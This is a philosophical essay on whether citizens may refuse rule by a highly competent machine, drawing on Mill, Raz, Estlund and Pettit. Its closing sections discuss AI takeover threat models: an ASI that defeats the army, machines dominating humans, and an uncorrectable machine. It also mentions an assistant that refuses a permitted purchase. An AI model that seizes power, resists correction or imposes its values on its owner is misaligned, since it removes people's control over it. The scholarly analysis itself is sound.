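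Grau takes the everyday idea partly from Cora Diamond, an American philosopher who has defended Williams against Singer. In a 1978 essay, she pointed out that we don't eat our dead. A corpse has no sentience or rationality, so our concern for these properties can't explain the practice. On her view, seeing someone as a human being, and not as something to eat, is one of the starting points of our moral thinking. Elizabeth Anderson gives another example that Grau finds illuminating: we think a child has a right to learn a language, but nobody thinks a chimpanzee does, even if it could learn one. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, who thinks we should judge each individual by its own capacities, grants that our treatment of the dead is hard to justify on that basis. He says we must then ask whether to doubt the theory or the practices.

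If Grau and Diamond are right, Savulescu's case doesn't refute Williams. But their defence accepts that substrate doesn't matter. If people made of silicon can be human in the sense that counts, neither Williams nor his defenders support a voter who objects to a machine ruler because it is made of silicon. He would have to object instead that the machine has no part in human life, since it was never a child, has nobody to bury and won't grow old.

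A more serious objection is that an artificial ruler has never been ill or poor, and so may well misjudge what illness and poverty are like. But experience of human life is a matter of degree, and it depends only loosely on species. A machine that had worked in a village clinic for thirty years would have seen more of human life than an emperor who had never left his palace.

### How much a shared humanity could justify

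Savulescu and his colleagues have also made what they think is a better case for favouring humans than Williams's. They begin with the burning building. If we learned that the people inside were permanently unconscious, we would feel much less need to use every possible resource to save them. This suggests that we felt that need in the original case mostly because the people trapped were persons, with self-awareness and lives of their own.

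Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, imagine a benevolent extraterrestrial in one room and a human in another, with time to save only one. If the human is permanently unconscious, they think we must save the extraterrestrial. If both are persons, it seems plausible that we are permitted to save the human.

To explain why, they borrow from the philosopher Thomas Hurka's defence of patriotism. Hurka thinks it is reasonable to favour fellow members of a group to the extent that they share a history and have produced something good together. A former SS soldier has no such reason to favour an old comrade, because the history they share is evil. A man has no such reason to favour an exact copy of his wife, because he and the copy have no history. Most citizens of a country never meet, but together they may have created a national health service. Similarly,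 humans have together produced science and the arts, and no other species took part. The three philosophers think this might permit us to save humanity rather than an alien civilization of greater value, "at least up to a point".

They don't think it permits much else. In their view, such reasons are so weak that they might serve only to break ties, once we have met our stronger duties to all persons. They even worry that partiality for humanity could just be speciesism.

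McMahan is harsher. He was Williams's doctoral student for seven years and assumed that Williams must have good arguments about animals. In his reminiscence, *Bernard Williams*, he calls the lecture "a profound disappointment". He accepts that a special tie, such as the one I have with my child, can give me a stronger reason to help someone. But he argues that it hardly affects my reasons not to do harm, since it would be absurd to think killing a stranger much less wrong than killing my child. He adds that being someone's parent justifies a great deal of favouritism, while being a fellow citizen justifies little. He places membership of the same species among the weak ties, next to membership of the same race.

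McMahan's distinction between helping and harming favors the voters. When they reject an artificial candidate, they withhold power from it but do it no other harm, provided nobody switches it off afterwards. Even a weak tie to other humans might be enough to justify that.

A bigger problem for this defence of the voters is that the people who lose most from the refusal are other humans, so someone who cares about humans above all has a strong reason to vote for the machine. To refuse it out of loyalty, he needs to think that a people should run its own affairs even when somebody else would run them better.

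### Foreign rule

Many people have preferred rulers from their own country to foreign ones. Manuel Quezon, who became president of the Philippines in 1935 while the country was still under American control, said he would prefer a government run like hell by Filipinos to one run like heaven by Americans. Hardly anyone thinks this made him a bigot. As the remark is usually quoted, though, he added that Filipinos could always change a bad Filipino government. If that was his reason, he was objecting to a government that Filipinos couldn't remove. That objection would apply equally to a Filipino dictator, but not to an American whom Filipinos had elected and could dismiss.

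John Stuart Mill, who worked for the East India Company for thirty-five years, also thought that foreigners usually governed badly. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) he wrote that foreign rulers don't know the country, don't share its people's feelings and depend on informants whom they can't judge. Worse, a free country that governs another answers to its own voters, who know little about the dependency and may want to profit from it. Mill still supported British rule in India. He notoriously believed that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it improved them, and he wanted a specialized body of administrators, like the Company's, to do the governing.

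Most of Mill's complaints concern competence and incentives. A machine that had run a country's paperwork for twenty years would know the country better than any viceroy, and it would have no voters at home to please, though it might have owners to please. So a supporter of the machine could accept nearly everything Mill said about foreigners. She would find it harder to accept his remark about barbarians, since the colonial officials who talked this way were also sure that they governed better than the natives could.

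More recent philosophers have asked why colonial rule would be wrong even if it were competent. Lea Ypi, in *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013), argues that it is wrong because it creates a political association that denies some of its members equal and reciprocal terms of cooperation. Her account doesn't depend on a nation's special claim to its territory or on any value in being ruled by people of one's own ethnic group. The same reasoning would count against the unchecked machine, because citizens would owe it obedience while it owed them nothing. It would not count against a machine that held office on the same terms as everybody else.

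Anna Stilz comes closer to the idea of loyalty. In *Decolonization and Self-Determination* (2015), she compares three explanations of why the colonies had to become independent. The first, an instrumental view, is that the empires governed them unjustly, which implies that a just empire could have stayed. The second, a democratic view, is that their people had no representation, which implies that an empire could have stayed if it had given them the vote. France tried something like this in Algeria, where it gave Muslims equal voting rights in 1958, four years into a brutal war. In 1962 they voted almost unanimously for independence, but the war makes it hard to know how much an earlier fair offer would have changed.

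Stilz prefers an associative view, on which people have an interest in taking part in shared political projects they can affirm as their own. A colony's subjects couldn't affirm institutions an empire had imposed on them, however well these worked. The 70 per cent who refused the machine could object on the same grounds without finding fault with its record. The machine's supporters therefore can't answer them just by saying that it would govern in the people's interests.

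But this view requires only that people can affirm their institutions, and they have sometimes done so with a foreigner at the top. In 1810 the Swedish parliament elected one of Napoleon's marshals, Jean Bernadotte, as heir to the throne. He never learned to speak Swedish properly, and his descendants still reign. From the late twelfth century, many Italian cities deliberately hired a foreigner as their chief magistrate, or podestà, because a local man would have belonged to one of the feuding factions. He usually served for a year or less, and he couldn't leave until officials had examined his conduct. The citizens accepted an outsider with great power over them because they had chosen him, could punish him and knew when he would go. A machine that ruled on those terms would be much easier to affirm than the one in the referendum.

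The sociologist Michael Hechter goes further in *Alien Rule* (2013), arguing that people come to accept foreign rulers who provide public goods effectively and treat them fairly, and that native rulers who fail to do so lose their legitimacy. He compares Taiwan and Korea, which Japan ruled until 1945. Koreans resisted much more, he argues, partly because Japan governed them less fairly and partly because it pushed aside more of the old elite in Korea than in Taiwan.

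Hechter's evidence concerns legitimacy in Weber's sense, meaning whether people accept their rulers, so it can't show that Japan had a right to rule Taiwan. People under a colonial police force may also accept their rulers because they have little choice. Still, if resistance to foreign rulers weakens when they govern fairly, much of that resistance responds to evidence, which is one way it differs from prejudice.

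### When self-rule is an excuse

Some demands for self-rule deserve less sympathy. After the American Civil War, black men in the South won the vote and elected black candidates to state legislatures and Congress. White Democrats denounced the new governments as rule by outsiders and their dupes. They demanded "home rule", and by 1877 they had got it, largely through fraud and violence.

White Southerners who opposed Black officials used much the same words as Quezon, but they wanted to exclude fellow citizens rather than a foreign power. Black Southerners had been born there, lived under the same laws, and were the majority in South Carolina and Mississippi. They stood for ordinary offices, from which the voters could remove them. Many white Southerners sincerely couldn't affirm a government with Black officials in it, so a theory like Stilz's can't count every such refusal. The obvious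 limit is that nobody can demand self-rule in order to deny their fellow citizens an equal share in it.

The machine in the referendum looks more like the empire than the black legislators, because it seeks power that nobody could take back. An accountable machine is harder to classify. It would seek an ordinary office on ordinary terms, as the legislators did, but it isn't obviously a fellow citizen. If it can't be harmed, taxed or imprisoned, it doesn't live under the laws as they did. This objection wouldn't apply to a machine that shared those burdens.

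A voter who would accept a human dictator but not the accountable machine is much harder to defend. He can't appeal to Ypi's argument, because a dictator doesn't offer equal terms either. He can appeal to Stilz's only if the people could regard the dictator's government as their own project despite having no part in running it. His only remaining reason is that the dictator is one of us, and many tyrants have said the same to their own nations.

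### Being represented by someone like oneself

Loyalty to one's own group also has defenders within democracies. In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women? A Contingent "Yes"* (1999), the Harvard political scientist Jane Mansbridge argues that the benefits of having a representative from one's own group outweigh the drawbacks in some circumstances. One drawback is that voters who trust a representative for being "one of us" may stop checking what he does. She thinks voters usually need a representative who serves their interests, whether or not he resembles them.

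Having a representative from one's own group can matter when a history of mistrust stops people from talking frankly to a representative from the group that mistreated them. It can also matter when an issue is so new that nobody has campaigned on it. In 1993 the United Daughters of the Confederacy asked Congress to renew the patent on their emblem, which included a Confederate flag. The request looked routine, but Carol Moseley Braun, the only black senator, saw at once what it meant. She made a furious speech, and the Senate reversed its earlier vote. Another senator couldn't have used opinion polls to decide what to do, because constituents hadn't yet thought about the issue.

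Mansbridge also thinks that representatives from a group can help when others have long doubted that the group can rule, or when past discrimination has made a government seem illegitimate to the people it shut out.

The case of the flag is most useful to a voter who doubts the machine. Rulers constantly face unanticipated questions, and someone who has lived a human life may notice that a rule is humiliating before anyone complains. A machine might learn to detect such things from millions of diaries and court records, and evidence could partly settle whether it had. The point about doubts over ability may also become relevant. If everyone came to believe that machines govern better, people might begin to regard humans as unfit to rule, and seeing some humans in office would help correct that.

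However, Mansbridge's argument is for including people. It supports putting more black and female members in a legislature, and it would be strange to read it as a reason to keep everyone else out. Applied to machines, it would support keeping some humans in government, perhaps a good many, but it wouldn't show that every ruler has to be human.

### Which group is on top

Williams remarks that most critically minded people seem to oppose group loyalty in dominant groups but favour it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. A society for the defence of Basque culture sounds admirable in a way that one for white culture doesn't. He calls the reason for this a good question but doesn't try to answer it. A likely reason is that weaker groups usually stick together to get or keep an equal standing, whereas stronger groups that do so are usually keeping others from having one. Williams's closing question,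 "Which side are you on?", is also the title of a song that Florence Reece wrote in 1931 for striking coal miners in Kentucky, and it would have sounded quite different coming from the mine owners.

Humans are the dominant group on the day of the referendum, because they hold every office. If the machine has interests, "humans first" is the slogan of the dominant group. But if the citizens vote for the machine, they will be subordinate from then on, with no later vote in which to reconsider.

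White South Africans faced a choice that was similar in some ways. In March 1992 their government held a whites-only referendum on whether to continue the negotiations that were leading to majority rule, and about 69 per cent voted yes. Those who voted no also talked about the survival of their people, but they stood to lose a monopoly of power and would each keep a vote equal to everyone else's. Citizens ruled by a machine would lose the vote altogether, so those who refuse such rule have a much better claim to the sympathy that people extend to the weak.

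The citizens would lose some of that sympathy if the machine instead asked to serve a single five-year term as finance minister, under a parliament that could dismiss it at any time. They would keep their vote and remain in charge whether or not they accepted. If they still refused because the machine wasn't one of them, they would be a dominant group using loyalty to keep an office to itself. Whether that wronged anyone would depend on whether machines can be wronged.

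## Whether greater competence gives a right to rule

Even someone with no particular loyalty to humanity may doubt that the machine's record entitles it to govern. The charge of prejudice rests on the assumption that public office should go to the best qualified candidate. Hardly anyone disputes that surgeons and pilots should be chosen this way, and philosophers have applied the same principle to rulers for over two thousand years.

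### Plato's navigator and Aristotle's king

In the *Republic*, Plato compares a city to a ship. Its owner, who stands for the people, is big and strong but rather deaf and short-sighted, and knows little about sailing. The sailors fight over the helm, though none of them has studied navigation and they insist that nobody can teach it. They drug the owner, raid the stores, and call the one man who understands the winds and the stars a useless stargazer. Plato thinks democracies treat wise people the same way.

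The Cambridge philosopher Renford Bambrough objected that a navigator knows how to reach a port but has no special right to choose which one. Similarly, the machine may know how to halve poverty without knowing how much liberty citizens should give up for it. Plato would answer that true philosophers know what is good as well as how to get it. We can grant this and suppose that the machine knows better than anyone what the country should aim at.

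Plato's pupil Aristotle doubted that the wisest few would do better than everyone together. He says in the *Politics* that a dinner to which many people contribute can be better than one person's, and that the guests are better judges of it than the cook. The American philosopher David Estlund argues similarly in *Why Not Epistocracy* that the person who scores highest in a college entrance test would score even higher working with the next best few, although adding them lowers the group's average ability. The machine likewise built its record working with ministers. They seldom overruled it, but they may have stopped its worst drafts, and nobody knows how it would have done alone.

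Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician, offered a different argument for letting large numbers of people decide. Suppose each voter has a 55 per cent chance of picking the better of two options, and the voters judge independently. A majority of 101 voters will then be right about 84 per cent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 more than 99.9 per cent. A big electorate could therefore outdo a machine that was right 95 per cent of the time. But real voters read the same newspapers and make the same mistakes, so their judgements are not independent. Even if they were, the majority of a large electorate would almost certainly be wrong if each voter were slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, thinks the obstacles to applying Condorcet's theorem to democracy are fatal.

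Aristotle also admits an exception to his argument, for someone who so far surpasses everyone else in virtue and political ability that the others have nothing to add. He compares such a man to a god among human beings, and says that for the others to claim to rule over him would be like claiming to rule over Zeus. Since they couldn't decently banish him either, Aristotle concludes that they should gladly obey him as a permanent king.

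This passage is the closest in classical philosophy to the case for letting the machine rule, but it requires outstanding virtue as well as ability, and twenty years of good budgets are mainly evidence of ability. It also relies on Aristotle's view that justice distributes offices by merit, just as it would give the best flutes to the best flute players, whatever their birth or looks. But giving someone a flute puts nobody under a duty to obey her, while supporters of giving her control of the police have to show that people would have such a duty.

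### When obeying serves the person who obeys

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz tried to explain such a duty from the perspective of those who would have to obey. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another" and answers that authority is a service to the people under it. Kirby (2017) sets out the conditions in *The Service Conception*. Under the normal justification thesis, an authority is legitimate for a person if following its commands would lead her to act better on the reasons she already has. Its commands must also rest on those same reasons. Finally, under the independence condition, acting on the right reasons must matter more in the case at hand than deciding for oneself.

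Suppose a machine sets the safety standards for electrical wiring, and a builder has to choose a cable for a kitchen. He already has good reasons to avoid starting a fire and to keep the bill down. Left to his own judgement, he fits an unsafe cable in one kitchen out of fifty. When he follows the machine's tables, he does so in one out of five thousand, at the same cost. So he does better by his own reasons if he obeys. All the conditions hold, since the machine also based its tables on the risk of fire and the price of cable, which he cares about, and nobody's life goes better for having chosen his own cable. If he has a hunch that a thinner cable would do, he should still fit the one in the table, even though a machine wrote it, because on Raz's view a legitimate command replaces his own weighing of the reasons.

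Now suppose the machine also arranges marriages. Nine in ten of the couples it matches are happy, compared with five in ten of those who choose for themselves. It orders a woman to marry a man she has never met, and she would probably be happier if she obeyed. The normal justification thesis alone would support the order, but the independence condition rules it out. Raz thinks people partly create their own lives by choosing their own relationships and projects. Raising the machine's success rate to 99 per cent wouldn't change this. She can still ask for its advice, which leaves the choice with her.

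In much of government, people seem to care more about good results than about making the decisions themselves. They want clean water and bridges that stay up, but few want to set the limits for lead or load. But a country also decides whether to allow assisted dying and which languages its schools should teach in, and many citizens would want a say in these decisions even if a machine would decide better. The machine's supporters can reply that one voter among millions decides almost nothing, so she would lose very little control over her own life. This is a good reply to Raz because his independence condition protects each person's control of her own life. Extending the condition to a whole people requires a further argument, such as Stilz's claim that citizens have an interest in shared projects they can affirm as their own. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues more broadly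 that the normal justification thesis doesn't capture what makes a democracy's authority legitimate.

Raz also gives little weight to the referendum result, because in Kirby's account of his view, consent can help make a government legitimate only if it almost meets the other conditions. People's beliefs may matter more. Raz says that authorities must be knowable to their subjects, and that someone who obeys still relies on herself, because her own judgement tells her whom to obey. Kirby argues that this makes sense only if an authority needs her to believe it is legitimate, whereas Raz's account of what governments may do for people with mistaken values makes sense only if it doesn't. If belief is required, the machine has no authority over a voter who has considered its offer and concluded that she shouldn't obey.

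Even without that requirement, Raz's theory wouldn't give the machine what it asked for, because a good record in some matters can't justify permanent control of them all. Authority in his sense varies by subject and by person. In one of his examples, an expert pharmacologist may not be under the government's authority on drug safety. Similarly, the machine could have authority over the builder about cables, but perhaps not over a leading electrical engineer, and not over anyone about marriage. It would lose that authority wherever it stopped doing better than the people it commanded. Raz thought that existing states also claim more authority than they have, so this objection isn't specific to machines.

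### What makes you boss?

Estlund calls the inference from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy. He asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon knows far more than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

Estlund thinks rule is legitimate only if its justification is acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. He doesn't require actual consent, because most people never consented to their government. Suppose the pope knows God's will. An atheist who doubts this is mistaken, but he is neither crazy nor vicious, and Estlund thinks nobody may coerce him on the basis of Catholic doctrine. He does, however, call some objections "morally weightless", such as those of people who reject any government based on equality because they think their own race has a right to rule others.

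Estlund uses this test against epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Mill proposed giving educated people extra votes. Estlund grants that a well-educated population governs itself more wisely, but says it doesn't follow that its educated members should have more power. People who get degrees might also be more racist, for example, which could cancel the benefit of their education. His *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006) replies to the economist Bryan Caplan with a similar argument about giving economists more votes. Estlund claims only that reasonable citizens could doubt the economists, not that their doubts are correct.

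A reasonable citizen could also doubt the machine, because it might have reduced poverty as the official statistics define it while making people's lives worse in ways nobody measured. But most of the 70 per cent who refused it don't dispute its record, and Estlund's argument is weakest where everyone agrees about who knows best. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, argues that it leaves some forms of rule by experts unblocked. Rule by a machine whose superiority no sensible person denied might be one of them.

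Lippert-Rasmussen gives another reason to doubt that experts should rule. The available options can depend on who decides. In a drought, for example, citizens might mostly keep to a water ration they had voted for, but cheat on a slightly better one that a machine imposed. The voters' ration would then save more water. Even a machine that foresaw the cheating couldn't choose the voters' plan instead, because that plan works only if people have voted for it.

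*Authority and Expertise* argues against expert rule in a way that doesn't depend on Estlund's test either. If the point of obeying an expert is to make up for our own unreliable judgment, then obeying mustn't depend on that same judgment. Citizens who can't tell a good budget from a bad one may also be unable to tell when the machine's budgets have started to go wrong. The builder is better placed to notice such errors, because kitchen fires are easy to count.

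### Whether a dislike of machines counts

Estlund's requirement seems too lenient toward bigots, because if a mistaken view can still count, a biased refusal might block a good government as effectively as a sound refusal would. Estlund replies that counting only true views would allow Catholics to coerce atheists if Catholicism were true. He admits that this doesn't settle the matter, and he leaves open which views to disqualify.

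Some reasons for refusing to be ruled by a machine clearly qualify. A voter may think that nobody should hold power forever, or that God gave humans the task of governing. The religious voter may be wrong, but he is in much the same position as the atheist.

It is harder to say whether the objection of a voter who simply finds machines repulsive should count. He differs from the racist in an important way, because he doesn't want to rule the machine, only to avoid being ruled by it. If the machine has no moral status, he isn't denying anybody's equality either. But Estlund also excludes merely selfish or fantastic objections, such as complaints that an arrangement doesn't make the objector king or gives too much power to the fairies. Bare repulsion probably shouldn't count either, because it gives other citizens no reason they could assess, and poor people would suffer if it prevailed. If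 the machine were a person seeking an ordinary office on ordinary terms, "never a machine" would look much more like the racist's objection.

Disqualifying this voter wouldn't help the case for the machine much, because one qualified objection is enough to defeat a justification, and other voters have raised several. The machine's supporters might do better with another of Estlund's ideas. He thinks that if it would be morally wrong for people to refuse consent to an authority, they are bound by it even if they refuse. His example is a society without criminal justice, whose members would be wrong to reject a fair system of jury trials. Supporters could say that rejecting a ruler who would end poverty is just as wrong. But people without courts have no decent alternative to juries, whereas the voters can keep the machine as a drafter without making it their ruler.

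Thomas Mulligan objects that Estlund's requirement would rule out democracy along with every other plausible form of government, since someone could reasonably reject any of them. If he is right, the requirement gives the voters no reason to prefer elected humans to the machine. Estlund thinks democracy meets the requirement because it does better than tossing a coin and doesn't require anyone to accept that some citizens are wiser than others. The philosopher Jason Brennan, who rejects equal votes, argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that citizens have a right not to be subject to incompetent decisions, just as a defendant shouldn't be bound by a jury that ignored the evidence.

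Brennan's principle is probably the best version of the idea that competence matters, and it avoids the expert/boss fallacy because it only rules out incompetent rulers. It could disqualify an elected government that didn't understand its own budget, but it wouldn't require voters to replace a competent government with a better one.

### Higher beings and moral experts

Ognjen Arandjelovic (2021), in *AI, Democracy, and the Importance of Asking the Right Questions*, wants to replace democracy with a system that makes more use of competence, which he insists wouldn't rank people by worth. But he firmly rejects letting AI make laws, at least while it isn't sentient.

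Others have wondered whether enhanced humans or machines might be worth more than we are. Nicholas Agar, in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, calls such beings post-persons. He points out that we already recognise several levels of moral status: a rock has none, a sheep has some and a person has more. He thinks the levels are unlikely to stop with us, because there is no limit to how well a being could reason about what to do. We can't describe the next level because understanding it would take abilities we lack.

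Agar is answering the bioethicist Allen Buchanan, who argued that personhood is a threshold and that reasoning better beyond it makes no difference to moral status. Agar compares moral status to the classes in a language school, where small differences don't matter within the intermediate class but a big enough one puts you in the advanced class. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Superhuman Moral Standing*, notes that we don't give more moral consideration to more rational people, so a superhuman might only be our equal. Douglas (2012), in *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status*, describes a model that David DeGrazia tentatively defends, in which all sentient beings have the same status but some are owed more because they have more or stronger interests.

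If Agar is right, the voters have even more reason to be careful. He thinks post-persons might be morally entitled to use us in medical experiments, as we use monkeys, and concludes that we shouldn't create them. Douglas (2012, *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*) answers that monkeys suffer partly because people mistreat them, while Agar assumes that post-persons would always treat us rightly. He adds that the value of post-persons' lives might outweigh the harm to us. Neither philosopher discusses who should govern. A patient whose life mattered twice as much as other people's would have a stronger claim to the last hospital bed, but no authority over the nurses. Government is also supposed to benefit the governed, so a ruler whose interests outweigh theirs would be an odd choice.

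Agar's claim about moral knowledge better supports the machine's claim to rule. He thinks we should defer to sincere beings who reason much better than we do, even about their own moral status. It still seems absurd to him that 0.999 recurring equals 1, but he believes it because better mathematicians do. So if the machine said justice required the citizens to obey it, perhaps they should believe that.

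The comparison with mathematics is doubtful. Anyone can check Agar's example with a little algebra: if *x* is 0.999 recurring, then 10*x* is 9.999 recurring, so 9*x* is 9 and *x* is 1. The voters could not check the machine's claim in this way, and they would have to trust that it was sincere when it had a great deal to gain. David Wasserman, another bioethicist, considers Agar's faith in moral expertise extreme even for someone who believes in moral facts. He also doubts that superior beings would conclude in good faith that they outranked us. If they didn't, deferring to their judgment would mean believing that we were their equals.

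Even a machine that was a perfect moral expert would only give voters a reason to believe what it says. A voter it convinced could vote for it, and her consent would be a much better basis for ruling her than its expertise. If she stayed unconvinced, she might be making a mistake about justice, but people who make such mistakes still keep their say in how they are governed.

### Experts and the public on AI's values

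A smaller version of this dispute has already started over who should choose the values that AI systems follow. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, compare leaving the choice to experts in ethics with giving it to everyone the systems affect. They think the case for a democratic choice begins with uncertainty about which values are correct. If we knew, we could justify imposing those values by showing that they were correct. Since we don't, defenders of democracy hope that choosing values by a fair procedure can justify imposing them.

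Steingrüber and Baum doubt that this hope is easy to fulfil. People may know their own interests better than experts do, but they sometimes vote against them. Condorcet's theorem would also apply to a panel of experts. Any democratic procedure also rests on values, such as equality, that somebody could reject, which is close to Mulligan's complaint. And experts could justify their choice without claiming to know the truth by using a decision rule designed for moral uncertainty. One such rule weights each moral theory by its plausibility and chooses the action that scores best overall.

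Some writers think the best argument for democracy is that experts might coerce people by imposing their values on them. Suppose an AI assistant refuses to buy meat. Its owner isn't coerced if he can switch to another assistant or walk to the butcher's, but he probably is if everyone has to shop through that one system. These writers therefore recommend combining expert judgement with public participation, and preventing any one system from becoming unavoidable.

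Citizens governed by the machine in the referendum would lack this safeguard, because if they were dissatisfied they could not switch police forces the way they can switch shopping assistants. The reasons for letting experts choose an assistant's values depend partly on people's freedom to switch, so they give much less support to letting an expert govern.

### What the voters owed the machine

If competence gives no right to rule, the voters who rejected the machine, though it was the most competent candidate, did not deny it anything it was owed, as long as they considered it fairly. This is true even if the machine is a person, and a better person than any of the voters.

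The people who voted to keep ministers in charge may still have been unwise. How unwise depends on how much better the country would be governed if the machine ruled instead of advising. The machine can still draft the same budgets and bills, and ministers can still accept nearly all of them, so the country loses only the benefits of those they reject or delay. If a minister rejects a good bill on hospital safety and patients die as a result, their families will have a serious complaint against the minister, and perhaps against the neighbours who voted to keep ministers in charge.

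## The objection to unchecked power

Ministers who can reject the machine's bills will sometimes reject a good one. A ruler whom nobody can overrule would avoid this problem. But in *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill argues that the old saying that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if people could be sure of a good despot is badly wrong. His reasons have little to do with whether the despot is human or artificial.

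### Mill's good despot

Mill first points out how much the saying assumes. The despot would have to know in detail what every branch of government was doing in every district, with only twenty-four hours in his day, or else choose a large number of honest and able people to do the work for him. Mill doubts that anyone with such abilities would take the job, except to escape something intolerable. He sets these difficulties aside for the sake of argument, but supporters of an artificial ruler don't need that concession, because a machine doesn't sleep and can read every file.

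Even so, Mill thinks a good despot would ruin the country, because absolute power makes a people passive. Few of us study a question when our conclusions can't affect anything. A shopkeeper with a say in whether to build a new harbour has a reason to find out what it would cost, and she loses that reason when somebody else decides. Mill expects most people without a say to know little about public affairs and to stop caring about their country because they have nothing to do for it. He considers a good despotism more harmful than a bad one in an advanced country, because comfort weakens the will to resist. He says the mild rule of Augustus prepared the Romans for Tiberius.

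This is a prediction about character, and Mill's evidence for it is weak. Many citizens in democracies pay little attention to politics, and one vote among millions gives the shopkeeper little reason to study harbours. If Mill is right, the damage may also have begun before the referendum. Ministers who seldom overruled the machine in twenty years may have stopped reading its drafts carefully, so his worry applies to machines that advise as well as those that rule.

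Mill also admits that a despot could avoid much of the harm by allowing a free press, local self-government and elected councils. But then the public would form its own opinions, and eventually a majority would oppose him. If he gave way, he would be a constitutional king whom nobody could remove. Otherwise he would have to crush the opposition or face a lasting conflict, which Mill is confident he would lose. It's much less clear that a machine in command of the police would lose such a conflict.

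Citizens under such a despot might have a great deal of liberty in practice, but Mill says they could never forget that they held it "on sufferance", and that in law they were the slaves of an indulgent master. This complaint would hold even if the people stayed active and well informed and their ruler had never used his power against them.

He makes an exception for emergencies. A free people may appoint a temporary dictator, as Athens did with Solon, if he uses all his power to remove whatever stands in the way of their freedom. The exception doesn't cover the machine, because it asked for permanent control.

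### Domination

The complaint about sufferance is central to Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, usually called republican because he traces it to ancient Rome. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Pettit says the Romans contrasted a free person with a slave, who depended on a master's will however much the master let the slave do. On the definition in *Republicanism* (1997), one agent dominates another to the extent that it has an arbitrary power to interfere with some of the choices open to the other.

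Interfering with a person's choice means removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, deceiving the person about it or credibly threatening to do one of these things. "Arbitrary" here means roughly "unchecked", so a power can be arbitrary even if its holder always uses it well. The choices that matter most are the basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and making contracts.

Suppose an employer could fire a worker for talking about politics, but lets her say whatever she likes at election time. Pettit thinks she has latitude but not liberty, since she speaks only with his permission. He proposes the eyeball test, which people pass if they can look each other in the eye without the other's power giving them good reason for fear or deference. Because the test depends on people's reasons rather than their feelings, a slave who fears nobody still fails, while a citizen who fears everyone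 may pass.

Governments interfere with everybody, at least by taxing them. Pettit holds that this interference need not dominate citizens if they share control of the government on equal terms and can contest its decisions. Under the machine's offer, they would have no control.

### A friendly master

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applies this theory to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost everything. Many people who fear superintelligence want to make it friendly, so that it keeps caring about human interests. Sparrow argues that even if they succeed, we would be in the position that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, described in 1970, when he said that with luck the machines might keep us as pets. A kind owner may let a dog roam the house, but can take that freedom away at any time.

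Sparrow argues that a friendly machine ruling over us would still be a dictator, even if it interfered only when that was good for us. One could answer that its power wouldn't be arbitrary, but on his reading of Pettit, interference is compatible with freedom only if the people affected could resist it. A government has to give them reasons for interfering, and if the reasons don't convince them, they must be able to stop the interference, as a last resort by overthrowing the government.

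Sparrow sees some merit in having the machine ask people what they want, follow their debates and carry out their decisions, because a machine can be a useful tool for reaching goals that humans have chosen. But people who worry about superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any attempt to limit its power. If so, we could not make it keep carrying out our decisions. Sparrow concludes that even a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, and that anyone who takes the prospect seriously should reconsider whether to build one.

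The most difficult case for Sparrow is a machine guaranteed never to want to harm us, which he admits strains our ideas about freedom and possibility. He thinks we remain subject to the machine's will if it could still harm us supposing it wanted to. If its design made it impossible for it ever to want to harm us, we might be free. But Sparrow isn't sure that such a machine would count as an agent, and he doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence. Permanently fixing its motives would also lock in any mistake in its idea of what is good for us.

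A citizen seems to have little reason to care which of these two machines she has, since both would leave her alone forever. The second might be safer if the first one's guarantee could fail, but then the first would not really be guaranteed to leave her alone.

The voters in the referendum don't need the most speculative part of Sparrow's argument, that a superintelligence could defeat all resistance. The machine asked for command of the police and an end to elections, and accepting would take away the citizens' ordinary means of resisting it, whether it was clever or stupid.

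### The same answer for a human ruler

An equally able human who ruled on the same terms would dominate the citizens just as much. Pettit's conditions for domination don't mention a ruler's species or what it is made of, and the standard examples, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, are slavery, tyrants' power over their subjects and men's power over women in patriarchal societies. A voter who refuses both rulers because either would dominate the citizens passes the substitution test, so the charge of prejudice fails against her.

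Some voters will use this argument without accepting what follows from it. Someone who objects to a machine's unchecked power but would gladly give the same power to a general he admires is using the argument as a rationalization.

The theory may also protect the machine. If the machine is a person with choices of its own, ministers dominate it when they can rewrite it or switch it off at will, just as it would dominate them if it took power. Sparrow sees a deep tension between the freedom of AI and our own. A voter who objects to domination as such can still keep the machine out of permanent office, but she should also want some checks on the ministers' power over it.

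### A machine that exists but does not rule

Since domination requires only the capacity to interfere, a machine might dominate people without holding any office. The voters turned down the offer but kept the machine as a drafter. If it is clever enough to take control of the police whenever it chooses, their freedom already depends on its choosing not to.

Bales accepts a similar view in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. He thinks AI systems would plausibly dominate humans, even without ever exerting control, if they ran crucial military and economic systems and used them to gain wealth and political power. He allows that AI systems concerned with human flourishing might build institutions to restrain the others, and he takes no position on whether Pettit and Sparrow are right about freedom.

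An essay posted on an online forum, *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, reaches a similar conclusion without a theory of freedom. In its main example, the American military research agency DARPA develops the first artificial superintelligence (ASI), and the head of the programme decides to seize power. The president sends the army to capture the data centres, but the machine defeats the army. Congress orders the agency to hand over control, and the agency refuses. Democracy would survive only if whoever controlled the machine allowed it to, even if a democracy had built the machine and it worked exactly as its makers intended.

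The essay concedes that unchecked power might be avoided in two ways. AI might improve slowly, with control of it spread widely at every stage and no new generation strong enough to overpower all the copies of the previous one. Or the machine might protect democracy and refuse orders to violate people's liberties. That would require a machine nobody could persuade to abandon its purpose, so nobody could correct it if its designers had made a mistake. A small group would still control its training, so legal oversight would have to begin before that group became too powerful to control.

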